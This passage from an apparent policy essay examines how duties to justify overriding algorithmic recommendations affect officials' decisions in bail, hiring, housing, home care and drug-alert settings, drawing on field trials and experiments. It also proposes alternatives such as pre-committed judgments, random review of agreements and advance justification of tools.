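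Automation bias seems to be less of a problem in court than in the flight simulator. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score for judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. A modest duty to justify overrides could deter many careless departures where officials already depart this often, but very few in a programme like Poland's, where staff rarely changed a profile.

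Bail also has a single legal purpose and an outcome that researchers can partly observe. A housing officer may depart from a ranking because a family has a sick child, and no later event will show whether that was right. Officials in some programmes also have information that the algorithm lacks, as Allegheny County's staff apparently did when a fault lowered some risk scores. The finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm is therefore not a sound estimate for caseworkers.

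### Overrides that follow officials' preferences

An official may follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a prejudice and reject it when it does not. The Dutch participants, for example, relied more on low scores for minority teachers. A duty to explain overrides would not have applied to these biased decisions, because they followed the algorithm's advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both kinds of decision in a much larger experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version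 left them out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. About a third had no AI, a third saw recommendations from the fair version and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice.

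The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals working without AI favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI replaced it with a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italians. Professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so some overrides of the fair AI brought discrimination back.

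The 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness when making such decisions, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In a longer account of the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations document, monitor and review overrides, and require an explanation for each.

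The experiment shows why someone should review overrides for bias, but not that a duty to explain them would reduce it, since no participant had to explain a decision. A biased official can usually find an acceptable reason. The professionals believed they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how an applicant came across in an interview, and a reviewer would struggle to disprove such a reason. The duty also would not have covered the harm done by the generic AI, which arose when people agreed with it.

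Choosing between two applicants is a reasonable model of allocating one vacant flat, and the participants were professionals who make similar decisions at work. But the stakes were small sums of money, and public officials are supposed to decide by need or entitlement, not by who will earn them the most. The finding that people follow biased advice as readily as fair advice probably applies to public officials better than the size of any particular bias does.

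### Scrutiny and blame

Recommendations can protect the people who follow them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. According to McKay's account of the research in *Who decides?* (2025), adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same. The judges were therefore responding to something other than new information about risk.

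Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would have raised that to 65 to 70. Albright suggests that the recommendation meant a mistake had less serious consequences for the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended leniency.

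The recommendation already makes agreement safer for the official, and a duty to justify overrides adds to this effect by making disagreement more work and easier to trace. Polish job counsellors' fear of being questioned about a changed profile fits this pattern.

Scrutiny can also increase agreement with algorithmic recommendations without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

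Voters are a different audience from a manager who reads reasons. They hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but seldom about a detained one who would have caused no trouble. Many public bodies face similarly lopsided criticism. Newspapers will report the death of a child whose family the county never visited, but rarely a needless visit. If a manager reads only overrides, officials face the same imbalance inside the agency, because only mistaken overrides lead to questions.

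Albright's finding probably applies to allocation better than most of the courtroom research does, because it depends on officials' wish to avoid blame and not on anything particular to bail. The direction of the effect will vary. In Kentucky the recommendation protected judges from blame for being lenient, but a recommendation to refuse a benefit could equally protect an official who refuses it.

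### Reasons that doctors give for ignoring drug alerts

Hospitals have long asked busy professionals to explain overrides. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software displays a warning, and the doctor often has to enter a reason before continuing. These warnings usually come from fixed rules.

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle and colleagues, 2007) analysed 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Doctors had to give a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but 53 percent of those entries amounted to no reason. Pharmacists, who check prescriptions before dispensing them, could have used only 20 percent of the reasons to judge whether the patient was in danger. Other common entries were that the patient was already taking both drugs or was being monitored.

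The doctors' decisions may have been sound even though the reasons they gave were poor. Many alerts warn of risks that a doctor has already considered, and if a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years, that is a good reason to continue. Doctors also see alerts so often that they learn to dismiss them. A council assessor who overrides a funding level once a fortnight has more time to write a useful reason.

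US organ allocation is a much closer comparison. Staff there skip many patients under time pressure and nearly always enter the same code. Making the field mandatory ensures that staff enter something, but not that they explain their decision. To get useful reasons, the agency has to limit how often it asks for them and make sure that somebody reads them.

### Asking for reasons for agreement too

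Requiring officials to give reasons whether they follow or override a recommendation removes the incentive to agree in order to avoid writing. It also matches the kind of accountability that worked in the 2000 experiment, in which people answered for the accuracy of their decisions.

If each reason takes two minutes, the light duty in the invented programme would take officials 1 hour and 40 minutes for 50 departures. Requiring a reason in all 1,000 cases would take them more than 33 hours. They would soon settle on a stock phrase for agreement, such as "score consistent with file", and the agency would learn very little from 950 of these.

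An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random fifth of cases, whichever way the official decided. The software would choose the cases only after the official had committed to a decision, so agreeing would save no work. This would cut the writing to about 200 reasons, which would take under seven hours. But four in five departures would go unexplained, which would be unfair to applicants who lose out because of them. A better arrangement might be to ask for a short reason for every departure and for a random share of agreements. This would weaken the incentive to agree but not remove it.

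The wording of the question also matters. An official asked "Why do you agree?" may just answer "because the score is right". Asking which fact in the file would most support a different level makes the official look for one. A reviewer can also check the answer. In the case of the woman who left her stove on, an official who answers "none" has clearly missed the stove incident.

### Recording a judgment before showing the score

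If officials enter a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's output, the agency can tell independent agreement from deference. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly asked professionals about their preferences before showing them any applicants, and could then trace how those preferences influenced later choices.

In the invented programme, officials' first judgments would help to explain the 92 errors that remain among agreements under the heavy duty. If officials had first entered the right answer in 60 of those cases and then followed the algorithm, the likely problem would be the duty or deference to the score, and making it easier to depart from the recommendation should help. If they had been right at first in only 10, removing the duty would do little, because they had mostly missed the errors. They would need better information or training.

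First judgments would also show changes that a departure rate misses. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave risk relative to other considerations. A housing officer might first put a family near the top of the list because of a child's schooling, then see a low risk score and move the family down. The final decision would match the score, and only the first judgment would show that the officer had set the schooling aside.

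This method requires the official to decide every case twice, which may use up the time the algorithm was meant to save. People may also defend a view once they have recorded it, as the Douglas County teams mostly did.

An agency could limit both problems by hiding the score in a random tenth of cases until the official has entered an initial decision. The software would need to lock that entry, since an official who could edit it later might change it to match the final decision. The agency could then compare these cases with the rest to see whether committing to a view early made decisions better or worse.

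### Random review of agreements

Recorded reasons and first judgments do not directly show whether a decision was right, so someone has to re-examine the case. An agency that already reviews departures can also review a random sample of cases where staff followed the recommendation. Of these records, only that sample would show how the results of a light duty to justify overrides differ from those of a heavy one.

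The sample has to be large. With 100 agreements from each version of the programme, reviewers would expect to find about 6 errors under the light duty and 9 under the heavy one. That difference could easily arise by chance. In a bigger programme with the same error rates, the agency would need to review about 1,300 agreements under each duty to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small council could not do this in a year, but several councils using the same questionnaire could pool their reviews.

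Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked 5 percent of sound agreements as errors, the error rates would appear to be about 11 and 14 percent instead of 6 and 9. The gap would hardly change, so the agency could still compare the duties, but it would think both versions of the programme were worse than they were.

Automation bias is a more serious threat, so reviewers should reach their own view from the evidence before they see the score or the decision. For home care, that would sometimes mean visiting the applicant.

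Random review also changes officials' incentives. If any decision may be checked, accepting a recommendation no longer fully protects them, and they have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions whether they accept or override. The agency can also share the review results with them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they lacked such feedback. A court that gave its judges this data might learn which of them belonged to the successful 10 percent and let those judges depart from recommendations more freely.

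### Justifying the tool in advance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that the main duty to justify should fall on the agency. He argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility for its failures to front-line staff. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency could go ahead.

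Green's proposal addresses the complaint about blame better than any change to the override form. An assessor who has 20 minutes and a questionnaire with no question about nights should not be held solely responsible for a wrong level when the people who chose the questions and set the workload made that error more likely. The proposal would require those people to defend their choices before anyone received a score.

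A council that wanted to rely on override reasons as a safeguard would have to show that they worked, which would produce evidence that is now missing. It could randomly assign some teams to give no reasons, some to write a sentence for each departure, and some to do that and also explain a sample of agreements. Reviewers who did not know the algorithm's scores could then check decisions from all three groups. Such a trial would cost far less than running an ineffective safeguard for years.

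Gaudeul and colleagues agree with Green that institutions need to supervise human oversight, but warn that this supervision can also fail. If an organisation's norms are biased, its leaders may approve a biased tool and see nothing wrong with the results. Outside review reduces that risk only if the reviewers have the expertise and data to challenge the agency.

People who approve a tool in advance also cannot foresee every case. By testing its questionnaire thoroughly on people with dementia, the council might have learned that it needed a question about nights. That testing would not have helped the daughter find out why her mother got level 3, or given the assessor a way to change the level.
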